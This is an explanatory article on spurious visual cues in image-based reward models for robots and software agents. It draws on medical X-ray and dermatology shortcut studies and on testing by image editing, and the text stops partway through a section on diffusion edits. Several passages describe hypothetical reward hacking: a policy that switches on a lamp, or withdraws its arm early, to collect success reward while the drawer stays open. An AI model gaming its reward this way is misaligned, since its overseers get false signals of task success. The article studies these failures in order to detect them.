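# Spurious visual cues in reward models that score behaviour from images

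## Reward models that score images, and what makes a visual cue spurious

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour. Many reward models now take camera images of a robot or screenshots from a software agent, usually with a written instruction, and return a number for how well the agent carried out the task. Engineers use them when nobody can watch every attempt or write a separate success test for every task. The score may follow task success, or it may follow something that usually appears beside success, such as a familiar scene, purposeful-looking motion, or a video that has run long enough.

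The program that chooses the agent's actions is the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy acts and receives a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that it collects more. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the quantity to maximise as $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$ at each step, with a factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the reward is learned, a model supplies $r_t$. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, describe that model as a map

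$$R(o_1, \dots, o_T;\, c) \rightarrow r_1, \dots, r_T$$

from the observations $o_1$ to $o_T$ and the instruction $c$ to a sequence of scores. Other models return a single score for the whole recording. One complete attempt at the task, recorded as images, is an execution; papers often say rollout or trajectory. Training looks for the policy whose executions earn the highest expected $R$. Whether the robot in fact did the task appears nowhere in that objective, and matters only as far as $R$ tracks it.

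Reward models for software agents fit the same scheme. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) defines an outcome reward model as a map from an instruction and a series of screenshots and actions to 0 or 1. The model that Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* takes only the instruction and the screen video, but many judges also take the agent's running account of its actions. A judge that receives screenshots can still rely mostly on this text. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *OSReward* that removing the text flipped 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while showing the judges a different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point.

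### Kinds of score and their uses

A success detector predicts whether the agent completed the task, either as a yes or no or as a probability. A similarity reward instead compares the current image with a sentence describing the goal or a photograph of it. An encoder turns each into a vector, and the reward is how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

A progress score, usually from 0 to 1, estimates how far the task has advanced at each moment or by the end. Lee and colleagues found that, on three simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained with learned progress scores did nearly as well as policies trained with a ground-truth reward, which is computed from the simulator's record of the task. Policies trained with a learned yes-or-no score did significantly worse.

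Preference models compare two executions and predict which better satisfies the instruction. A common version gives each execution a utility $u$ and sets the probability that A beats B to a logistic function of $u(A) - u(B)$, so only the ordering of the values is meaningful. Discriminators, which come from imitation learning, are classifiers trained to distinguish expert demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour. The policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as expert.

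One network can return several of these at once. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) started with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input, and trained it on more than a million executions to output progress, success and preference. Several of the experiments discussed below test the resulting model, also called Robometer.

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and found scores used to filter demonstrations, train policies, rank candidate actions before the robot executes one, and compare whole policies. Robometer's published training recipe also uses a score to end an attempt once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. These uses differ in how much error they tolerate. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point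 out that to pick the best of several finished executions, the model only has to rank them correctly, whereas training on a score will push a policy towards whatever the score overvalues.

### Changing one thing at a time

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, warn that rewards computed from generic visual features can respond to camera shifts, lighting or background instead of the state of the task. Correlation with success is not enough to identify such spurious cues, because a closed gripper and a bright room may both accompany success in the data. The difference between them is whether changing one, with everything else held fixed, changes success.

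Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formalise this in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let $X(z)$ be the input that would have arisen if some feature $Z$ had taken the value $z$, with everything else fixed. They call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant if changing $Z$ does not change its output, so that $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all $z$ and $z'$. For a reward model, a visible feature is a spurious cue if changing it alone changes the score but would not change whether the task was done. The second condition excludes features such as a gripper opening too early, which should change the score because it changes the outcome.

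Whether a cue is spurious also depends on the instruction. A lit lamp is irrelevant to "close the drawer" but is the goal of "switch on the lamp". Veitch and colleagues likewise let the analyst decide which dependencies count as spurious for each use.

The definition compares pairs of inputs, but only one of each pair can be observed, because a given execution took place with the lamp either on or off. With images, an experimenter can create the other input by making a counterfactual edit, a copy of the picture in which only one feature is changed. Comparing the scores of the two pictures directly measures that feature's effect.

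Veitch and colleagues describe two ways an irrelevant feature can come to predict success. A common cause may affect both, as when the most skilled operator happens to work in the evening with the lights on. Or the way people collect the data may link them. Robot datasets are vulnerable to this second problem because recorded demonstrations are mostly successes, and failures often have to come from somewhere else. Robometer's training set, for example, takes some of its failed executions from automated policy runs and from collections made for failure detection. If successes come from one set of rooms and failures from another, the look of the room can predict the label.

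### The lamp in the corner

Suppose a laboratory trains a success detector on images of 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at closing a drawer. A desk lamp at the edge of the picture is on in 95 of the successes and 10 of the failures, so the rule "lamp on means success" correctly classifies 95 successes and 90 failures, or 92.5% of the attempts. Suppose also that the gap in an open drawer is only a few pixels wide, and the model can judge the drawer itself correctly only 80% of the time, for both successes and failures. Training to reduce error then pushes the model towards using the lamp, because the lamp rule has an error rate of 7.5%, compared with 20% for judging the drawer.

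Letting the model use both sources does not help. A lit lamp is 9.5 times as common among successes as among failures, while a reading of "drawer open" is four times as common among failures as among successes. If mistakes in reading the drawer are unrelated to the lamp, a lit lamp beside an apparently open drawer still favours success, by 9.5 to 4. In the opposite conflict, a dark lamp favours failure by 18 to 1, and an apparently closed drawer favours success by only 4 to 1. The best yes-or-no verdict therefore always follows the lamp.

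If somebody then leaves the lamp on permanently, the detector classifies every execution as a success. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no question.

Plain accuracy can hide this kind of collapse when the classes are uneven. Sun and colleagues assembled 284 hard recordings of computer-use agents, about 70% of them failures. The best of 27 VLM judges reached 69.7% accuracy, about the same as a judge that always answers "fail". That judge would score only 50% on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and on failures.

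The other measure that recurs in this literature is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Chance is again 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold between pass and fail, so it can disagree with balanced accuracy about the same model. For example, suppose the detector that uses both lamp and drawer reports a probability. With the lamp stuck on, it gives about 97% when the drawer looks closed and about 70% when the drawer looks open. Both figures are above one half, so every verdict is "success" and balanced accuracy stays at 50%. AUROC is 0.80 because the scores are still higher when the drawer looks closed, and a stricter threshold would separate the two cases. A detector that had learned only the lamp would score 0.5 on both measures.

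A test set drawn the same way as the training set won't reveal any of this. The lamp is again on in about 95% of successes and 10% of failures, so the lamp rule again scores about 92.5%. A team comparing test scores would choose it over a model that judges success from the drawer and scores 80%.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the training data and on test data from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, where rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would all have worked. Its accuracy fell to chance when position no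 longer indicated the answer.

The lamp is slightly easier to identify as a spurious cue than the stars and moons, because it disagrees with the outcome in 15 of the 200 executions. The lamp rule gets all 15 wrong. Veitch and colleagues derive a check that uses such cases. When the outcome affects what the image shows, as in a recording of a drawer, a predictor that ignores the lamp must give the same distribution of scores to successes with the lamp on and successes with it off. The same holds for failures. Passing this check is necessary but doesn't prove that the predictor ignores the lamp, and someone must suspect the lamp before running it. Here, the comparison among successes would also rest on only five executions with the lamp off.

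In the example, the lamp is a more reliable cue than the model's view of the drawer, but a model can also rely on a cue without that advantage. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They varied both properties in artificial datasets with two features. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one, and when the gap in availability was large enough, they did so even if it was less predictive. Linear models were relatively free of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer produced it. In a version with pictures, a standard image network relied more on the object that covered more pixels than on a smaller, more predictive one. Robot scenes often have a similar layout, with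 a large background and a small patch near the gripper that shows whether the task succeeded.

### Three errors behind one high score

When a reward model gives a failed execution a high score, the score alone does not show what went wrong. Tian and colleagues recorded a robot that was told to lift a lid with both hands and set it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models they tested still gave high scores. They suggest that the models put too much weight on signs of progress that merely correlate with success. That is plausible, but the same scores would result if the contact was hard to see from the camera, or if the models failed to match the bowl mentioned in the instruction to the one on the table.

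The first explanation is a misleading cue. The image contains enough information to judge the behaviour, but the score also depends on something else. This can be detected by changing the cue while keeping the instruction and the outcome fixed, and checking whether the score changes.

Missing evidence is a separate problem. If a success and a failure look identical from the camera's position, any function of those images must give them the same score, and further training on that view cannot teach the model to distinguish them. The model needs another view or the option to answer "cannot tell". For the benchmark that accompanies their survey, Liang and colleagues labelled whether each camera view of real robot executions showed enough to judge the task. More than a third of the single views were partly or wholly insufficient, and none of the 27 evaluators they tested had a way to report that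 a view was insufficient.

The remaining possibility is that the model fails to connect the instruction to the right object, often called a grounding failure. Everything relevant is in view, but the model does not use the words that identify the object. It then typically gives a high score to a wrong-object failure, an execution that performs the instructed action on something the instruction did not name. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) illustrates this with one selected example, in which a robot told to put an onion in a pot leaves the onion on the table and puts an egg in the pot instead. Four baseline models grade the result 4, 5, 5 and 5 out of 5, where the correct grade is 1. *ARS* (2026) describes a controlled simulation test in which several reward systems credited progress under wrong-object instructions even with only two candidate objects in the scene.

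The diagnostic for grounding reverses the earlier one by keeping the video fixed and changing the instruction. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Robometer on a task where the original instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. When the instruction was changed to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to executions that opened the middle drawer than to those that opened the upper one. Its scores reflected the instruction to open a drawer, but not which drawer was named.

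Their figures also show how easily an overall AUROC can hide the fault. Across 512 executions of the policy that had not been trained for reward, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of .850, but against wrong-object failures alone the AUROC was .539, close to chance. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for each type of failure, and wrong-object failures made up only about a sixth of the total. The rest were mostly attempts that made no progress, which Robometer distinguished from successes more than nine times in ten. Wrong-object failures are hard negatives, meaning failed examples that look much like successes, and a test set with few of them gives little information about how a model handles them.

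The survey by Liang and colleagues groups wrong objects and misleading motion in one category, which covers whether credit follows the specified effect and object. Separating them is more useful for diagnosis because one requires changing the picture and the other requires changing the words.

Real cases can combine grounding failures, spurious cues and missing evidence. In a second task from Luo and colleagues, a robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stands nearby. When the decoy was a similar red, Robometer gave higher scores for stacking whichever cube started in a particular one of the two positions. When the target started in the other position, stacking the decoy earned .67 on average and stacking the target .55. Confusing the two reds is a grounding failure, while starting position is a spurious cue because it has no bearing on success. With a blue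 decoy, the cube's identity affected the score more than its position did, so how far the cue could distort the score depended on how well the model told the cubes apart. Position may also affect how clearly each cube appears in the images, in which case missing evidence contributes too.

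## Shortcuts found in medical image classifiers

Medical imaging researchers were documenting misleading cues by 2018, well before the robot studies described above. A classifier that estimates the probability of a disease from an X-ray has the same form as a success detector, with the diagnosis in place of the task outcome. The best-known cases, from 2018 to 2023, mostly concern convolutional networks, which are older image models than today's VLMs. They are still worth studying because the investigators usually traced the problem to a specific cue and measured how performance changed without it.

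### When the hospital predicts the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used X-rays from Indiana University's network only for testing. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Part of the gap was real, since most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines used on inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Looser labelling at Mount Sinai may also have contributed.

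A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images pooled from the two hospitals. Its AUROC was much lower within any single hospital: 0.805 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 at NIH and 0.815 at Indiana.

A score that only identifies the hospital can reach a high AUROC on images pooled from Mount Sinai and NIH. AUROC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. Based on the published pneumonia rates, nearly three quarters of the pooled pairs consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it, and the score ranks all of these correctly. In about a quarter of the pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the score does no better than chance. Its AUROC should therefore be roughly 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 from a rule that ranked images only by their hospital's pneumonia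 rate.

A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but it did not need them. In NIH images divided into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with no errors. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates, so even the within-hospital AUROC of 0.805 may partly reflect a cue of this kind.

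To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
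| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did better on the internal test as the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, but it did no better on the Indiana collection. With only 39 pneumonia cases, the Indiana figures are imprecise, so the apparent decline there is less certain than the internal rise.

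Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained classifiers on data with an extreme version of this fault, in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their negatives were 112,120 NIH images, and their positives came from an online collection of 408 images gathered largely from figures in scientific papers. Their networks had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from Spanish hospitals. The paper describes this as losing half the predictive performance, which is right if performance is measured from chance (0.5), since the margin fell from 0.49 to 0.26.

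Training on the Spanish data instead did not help. Its positives and negatives came from the same region and the same research team had published both, but they belonged to separate collections. AUROC fell from 0.995 internally to 0.70 on the first dataset. The gap persisted when DeGrave and colleagues used simpler models, and when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

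They then tried to identify the cues, starting with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows drawn on published figures, image edges and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19.

For a broader search, the researchers trained one image generator to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and another to do the reverse. Each was trained against a discriminator that learned to distinguish its output from real images of the target class. If $G$ makes an image positive and $F$ makes it negative, training also penalises the difference between $F(G(x))$ and the original $x$, which discourages needless changes. The generators altered lung opacity, a genuine sign of disease, but they also frequently added or removed markers and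 changed border brightness. When the researchers tested the classifiers on the altered images against the original labels, AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.14 for one dataset and 0.11 for the other. The classifiers now mostly ranked the images in reverse, so the generators had changed most of what the classifiers relied on. Because lungs, markers and borders changed together, this test could not separate their effects.

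DeGrave and colleagues manually swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes the predicted probability from about one in a million to about one half. Of 1,000 control swaps using random patches of the same size, only four raised the score more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised its score far more than most random patches did. Because the images were selected, these tests show that a marker can strongly affect the score, but not how often it does. In another pair, where the saliency maps had not highlighted the markers, swapping them had no more effect than swapping random patches.

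Passing an external test would not have shown that these classifiers were free of shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found the difference in patient positioning in both datasets, so some of the remaining 0.76 could come from a shortcut. They also found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals they were not trained on. If either is associated with COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a classifier can use it at both.

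Removing the visible markers does not stop classifiers from learning shortcuts. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes classifiers that still learned source-specific cues from images cropped to the lungs. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied two possible shortcuts, contrast and sharpness, which depend on equipment and processing. Cropping cannot remove them because they are spread over the whole picture, and a saliency map that highlights the lungs cannot show whether the network is responding to disease there or to sharpness.

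Their method tests the dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. They took 46,894 X-rays with no disease findings, divided them at random into two classes, and changed the sharpness of one class. A network trained to separate the classes can learn only sharpness. This "detective" could not distinguish COVID-19 patients from others in a dataset where both came from the same hospitals and period, but did so perfectly once they added a sharpness difference between the two groups. They built another detective for contrast in the same way.

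On COVIDx, a public dataset, the sharpness detective separated positives from negatives with an AUROC of 0.84 and the contrast detective with 0.81, although neither had been trained on a diseased lung. On three other COVID-19 datasets, curated by medical professionals, both scored near 0.5. Zhang and colleagues then compared diagnostic models. A model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its internal test but between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three other datasets. A model trained on the same-hospital data scored 0.78 internally and between 0.75 and 0.79 elsewhere. COVIDx may contain further shortcuts, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole drop. As with the lamp rule, comparing internal scores would have favoured the model that performed worse on other datasets.

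### Ink and chest drains

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) changed only one thing on the patient, whereas comparisons between hospitals change many at once. The change was violet surgical ink, which doctors often use to mark a suspicious mole before removing it. Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 skin lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without the ink, and gave both sets of images to a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The ink has no bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous, so adding it is a physical version of the counterfactual edit.

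The network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles without ink and 58 with it. Specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly passed, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. The network caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, so a hospital that tracked only missed cancers would have seen a slight improvement.

AUROC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink raised melanoma scores for both benign and malignant lesions, so many moles crossed the threshold but the ranking stayed mostly the same, as with the permanently lit lamp in the earlier example. AUROC could fall further if only some lesions carried ink, because a marked mole could then score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

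When the investigators cropped the marked images to the lesion, the network flagged only 3 benign moles, and AUROC rose to 0.993. This was higher than on the unmarked originals, so cropping probably removed other distractions as well as the ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned the association because marked lesions in its training data were mostly melanomas. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment shows only that the ink affected the network's classifications, not how the network learned the association.

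A classifier can detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by recognising the chest drain used to treat it. A pneumothorax occurs when air leaks into the space around the lung, and doctors commonly insert a tube to let the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, while the collapse can be subtle. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images whose AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. When the researchers labelled the test images for drains, they found that the AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

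Drains were present in 80% of the positive test images, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The network worked worst on untreated patients, for whom a pneumothorax can be fatal. A test at another hospital might not reveal the fault, because other hospitals also treat the condition with drains. Zech and colleagues had made the same point about chest tubes a year earlier.

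Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A class such as "pneumothorax" contains unlabelled subsets, and a classifier can do well on average while failing on one of them. Shortcuts are one cause, but a classifier can also fail without any misleading cue because the evidence in the image is faint. In a separate test on hip fractures, for example, a network with an AUROC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

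The gap between patients with and without drains shows where the network fails, and the most likely reason is that it relies on the drain. The result does not prove this, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how ill the patients are or which machine took the picture, and the researchers did not edit drains in or out of the images.

They compared three ways of finding such subsets. An expert can list them in advance and label the test data, but this misses any subset the expert does not think of. An auditor can study the errors, as the radiologist did here, but has to recognise the pattern. An algorithm can cluster the network's internal features and look for groups with unusually many errors. On the pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so clustering would have pointed to the problem. Clustering did not separate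 the known subsets well on a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

### Do newer classifiers have the same problem?

Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds signs of shortcuts, though some of the measured effects are smaller. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which six models trained to match X-rays with text all performed better on images with drains. Its own test used the internal features of one of these models, MedCLIP, and found an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than the one from 2019. But another network had labelled the drains for patients without pneumothorax, and it missed a drain in three of the five such images that the researchers inspected. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. *RoentMod* (2025), which uses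 edited X-rays, also points to possible shortcut use in state-of-the-art models that diagnose several conditions at once.

Classification errors still vary with properties of the whole image. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped X-rays only by how their signal was distributed between coarse and fine detail. Accuracy varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and mix of diagnoses, in some comparisons nearly twice as much. The pattern held for three network architectures, and visible or demographic differences did not readily explain it. These results don't establish that the classifiers use sharpness as a cue, because accuracy would also vary with image quality if blurred images simply contained less evidence of disease.

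*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes shortcut use in medical classifiers as established but its internal mechanism as unknown. Chest drains have become a standard test case for proposed remedies. For example, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds training sets in which 75% of pneumothorax cases have a drain. Hidden subsets remain hard to check because the records needed to define them are often incomplete or missing, a problem that *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses.

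### From diagnosis to reward

Robot datasets that draw successes and failures from different places have the same design as the COVID-19 X-ray data, and the camera, the style of movement or the video compression may then predict the label. The lamp example in the previous section included 15 executions in which the lamp did not match the outcome, and training can give such cases extra weight. There are none when every success comes from one source and every failure from another. Janizek said of the X-ray data that techniques that reduce weaker associations do not work on a perfect one (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021).

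When Zhang and colleagues ran their contrast detective on a mixture of real X-rays and realistic synthetic ones, it distinguished them almost perfectly. A reward model trained on real successes and synthetic failures could learn the same kind of difference.

In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advised that each institution contribute both positive and negative cases. The equivalent for robots is to collect successes and failures in every room, with every camera and from every type of operator. The pneumonia study also suggests an easy check: computing AUROC separately within each source. If a reward model scores 0.93 on pooled data and 0.75 inside each laboratory, it has probably learned differences between the laboratories.

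Hidden stratification also occurs in reward models, and Robometer's wrong-object failures were an example. Robot recordings may contain a counterpart to the chest drain, a visible consequence of the outcome that is not part of it. If operators withdraw the arm only after they see the drawer close, a withdrawn arm will predict success. A policy that withdraws the arm early could then earn credit while the drawer is still open.

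The analogy between medical image classifiers and reward models fails once the policy starts to respond to the score. Patients' images come from a distribution $p(x)$ that does not depend on the classifier's output, and the harm from a shortcut is the error it causes, averaged over $p$. In reinforcement learning, the executions come from a distribution $p_\pi(x)$ that shifts as training changes the policy $\pi$ to raise its score.

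Errors that raise the score can therefore become more common, even if they were rare in testing. Suppose the desk lamp from the earlier example is within the robot's reach and starts switched off. The detector reports success whenever the lamp is on and failure whenever it is off, so closing the drawer earns no reward. If the robot can press the switch 95% of the time, doing so earns an average reward of 0.95. In the original data, the lamp was on in 10% of failures. After training, about 95% of executions could be failures that the detector labels as successes. A melanoma classifier's score, by contrast, does not cause a mole to acquire violet ink markings.

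A cue that the policy cannot change may do less harm in training than in diagnosis. If the colour of a wall adds the same amount to the score of every execution of a fixed length, the ranking of behaviours stays the same, and the policy can still learn from the remaining differences. The wall becomes a problem if it obscures those differences, if the team compares policies trained in different rooms, or if a fixed threshold decides when an attempt has succeeded. Surgical ink similarly reduced ranking performance modestly and performance at the threshold by a large amount.

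Test results also tend to stay valid longer for a medical image classifier than for a reward model. A hospital can check a classifier on last year's patients and expect next year's images to look much the same, unless it buys new equipment or starts to serve a different population. A reward model's test set usually consists of executions by people or by earlier policies, and training moves the new policy away from these and toward whatever behaviour scores higher.

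## Testing for a cue by editing the image

Editing images lets testers check a reward model on cases its test set lacks, such as a failed attempt with the lamp on, before a policy starts producing many of them. It also lets them test cues that, unlike the surgical ink in the melanoma study, are hard to add or remove physically.

### Measuring a cue's effect

Suppose an engineer suspects the lit lamp. The engineer takes failed executions in which the lamp is off, makes a copy of each image $x_i$ in which the lamp is on and nothing else differs, and scores both versions. If $x_i^{+}$ is the copy, the average effect of adding the cue to $n$ failures is

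$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R(x_i^{+}) - R(x_i)\right].$$

The engineer then works in the other direction, switching the lamp off in $m$ images of successes where it was on:

$$\Delta_{\text{remove}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[R(x_j^{-}) - R(x_j)\right].$$

To judge whether these effects are large, the engineer also needs to measure how much the real outcome raises the score, by closing the drawer in the same failed scenes and leaving the lamp off. A lamp effect of 0.05 is minor if closing the drawer adds 0.80, but serious if it adds only 0.06.

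Sorting existing images by whether the lamp is on cannot replace the edited pairs, just as comparing patients with and without chest drains could not establish the cause. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from reward models for text. If the negative replies in a dataset also contain more typos, a comparison of average scores by tone will include the effect of the typos.

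Suppose the failures score 0.20 on average. Adding the cue raises the mean by 0.45, to 0.65, while turning the failures into real successes without the cue raises it by only 0.30, to 0.50. On average, a failure with the cue then outscores a success without it, so a policy that could produce either equally reliably would get more reward by failing with the cue present.

Success still adds 0.30 to the score, so these numbers do not show that the model ignores the task. Nor do they show that the score rises for every failure, because a mean rise of 0.45 could be the same rise in every image or a rise of 0.80 in nine images out of sixteen and none in the rest.

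They also leave out the case where the drawer is closed and the lamp is on. If such images score 0.95, the two effects add up, and closing the drawer adds 0.30 whether or not the lamp is on. Training would then favour a policy that does both. If they score 0.66, closing the drawer adds only 0.01 once the lamp is on, and a policy that has learned to use the switch gains almost no extra reward by also doing the task.

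Removing the cue from successes distinguishes these two situations, because it lowers the score by 0.45 in the first and by 0.16 in the second. Adding the cue to failures measures how much undeserved credit a policy could collect, removing it from successes measures how much credit a policy would lose by doing the task without the cue, and neither amount can be calculated from the other.

### Covering, pasting and erasing

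The simplest edit is to cover part of the image. The tester does not need to name a cue, only the region the right answer should depend on. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect five conditions in 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They trained some networks on whole images, some on images with the lungs covered, and some on images showing only the lungs.

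When a rectangle covered the lungs in both training and testing, the networks still reached an AUROC of 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs). A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion. The images therefore contain a good deal of usable information outside the lungs. Networks trained on whole images appear to use it, because for all five conditions they did better on images without the lungs than on images of only the lungs.

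Part of this could be legitimate, because an enlarged heart lies between the lungs and fluid can collect just outside a mask that follows their outline. The rectangle covers more of this evidence, so the results with it are harder to explain this way. A radiology resident who looked at 35 cases with the lungs covered by one of the two masks identified the condition in only two.

Sourget and colleagues used the same method on 1,345 photographs of the retina to test networks that detect glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The networks' AUROC was 0.78 when they saw only the disc, 0.58 when a tight mask hid it and 0.44 when a rectangle did, as one would hope. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, AUROC rose to 1.0. The networks had apparently learned to use the size of the disc, which on its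 own is not a sign of glaucoma, although the larger opening also revealed tissue around the disc. Even so, the first results alone would have wrongly suggested that the networks were relying on the right features.

To test a robot's reward model, an engineer could mask the gripper and the object it handles in each image. If the model still separates successes from failures, something elsewhere in the image predicts the outcome. The test does not identify the cue, and the model's scores may be unreliable because an image with a large blank patch is unlike its training images.

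Pasting and erasing objects gives a more specific answer. DeGrave and colleagues used this kind of test when they swapped left-right markers. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) erased objects from 100 photographs, filled the holes with plausible background (inpainting), and left the things that usually accompany the missing object. They then asked VLMs whether the object was there. A model that relies on context may still report an erased keyboard because the monitor and mouse remain in the image.

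The measure is the model's error on the erased object minus its error on a control, an unrelated object that is also absent from the edited picture. A general tendency to answer "yes" affects both questions, so the subtraction largely cancels it. The test for text in the image compared pasting in a word that named an absent object with pasting in the name of an object that was present. Reliance on the pasted word predicted which models real handwritten stickers would mislead, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across nine models that were not used to design the measure.

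A model's reliance on context was a poor predictor of its reliance on text, so each cue needs its own test. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) lists other edits that can raise a VLM judge's score for a generated picture without making the picture fit its description any better, including drawing boxes around objects and adding brightness.

### Edits made by a diffusion model

Some cues are hard to cut out or paste in. A pacemaker in an X-ray, for instance, overlaps ribs and lung, and its wires run across the chest. Researchers now make such edits with diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. In training, a computer mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a real image $x_0$:

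$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise level $t$ rises, so the picture gradually disappears. The network learns to predict the noise, so it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time to produce a new image. To edit an existing picture, one adds only part of the noise and then removes it. The large structures survive and the network redraws the details. The redrawing has to be steered towards the intended change.

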